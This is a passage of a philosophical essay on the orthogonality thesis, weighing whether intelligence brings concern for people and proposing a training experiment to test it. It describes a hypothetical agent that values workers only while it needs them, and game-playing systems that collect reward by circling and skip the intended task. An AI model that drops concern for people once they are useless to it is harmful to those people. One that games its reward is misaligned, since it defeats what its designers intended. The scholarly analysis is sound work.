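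Concern for other people might still be useful for any goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) considers the view that a truly intelligent agent would take a long view, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so would help it achieve whatever it wants. The paper rejects this partly by appealing to the orthogonality thesis, but that begs the question against anyone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom. The example of the paperclip-and-staple agent is a better objection. The agent would consider the steelworkers for as long as it needed them to supply wire, and it would avoid permanently losing a mine. If it could one day run the steelworks without the workers, it would no longer have a reason to consider them, but a wise person still would.

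Dung frames the issue more usefully. He says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The evidence from reinforcement learning mostly counts against this, because developers can train systems to be very good at collecting almost any reward. Game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as their designers intended.

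But Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to produce an agent that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a highly intelligent system that is indifferent to people, even though such a system is possible.

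Railton's suggestion is therefore a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis than for Bostrom's version. Researchers could test it by training similar systems, rewarding only some of them for concern for people, and checking whether the indifferent systems were worse at unrelated tasks. Consistently worse performance would be evidence of a real connection between ability and ends. If the indifferent systems were just as capable, developers could not count on greater intelligence to give a system better ends.
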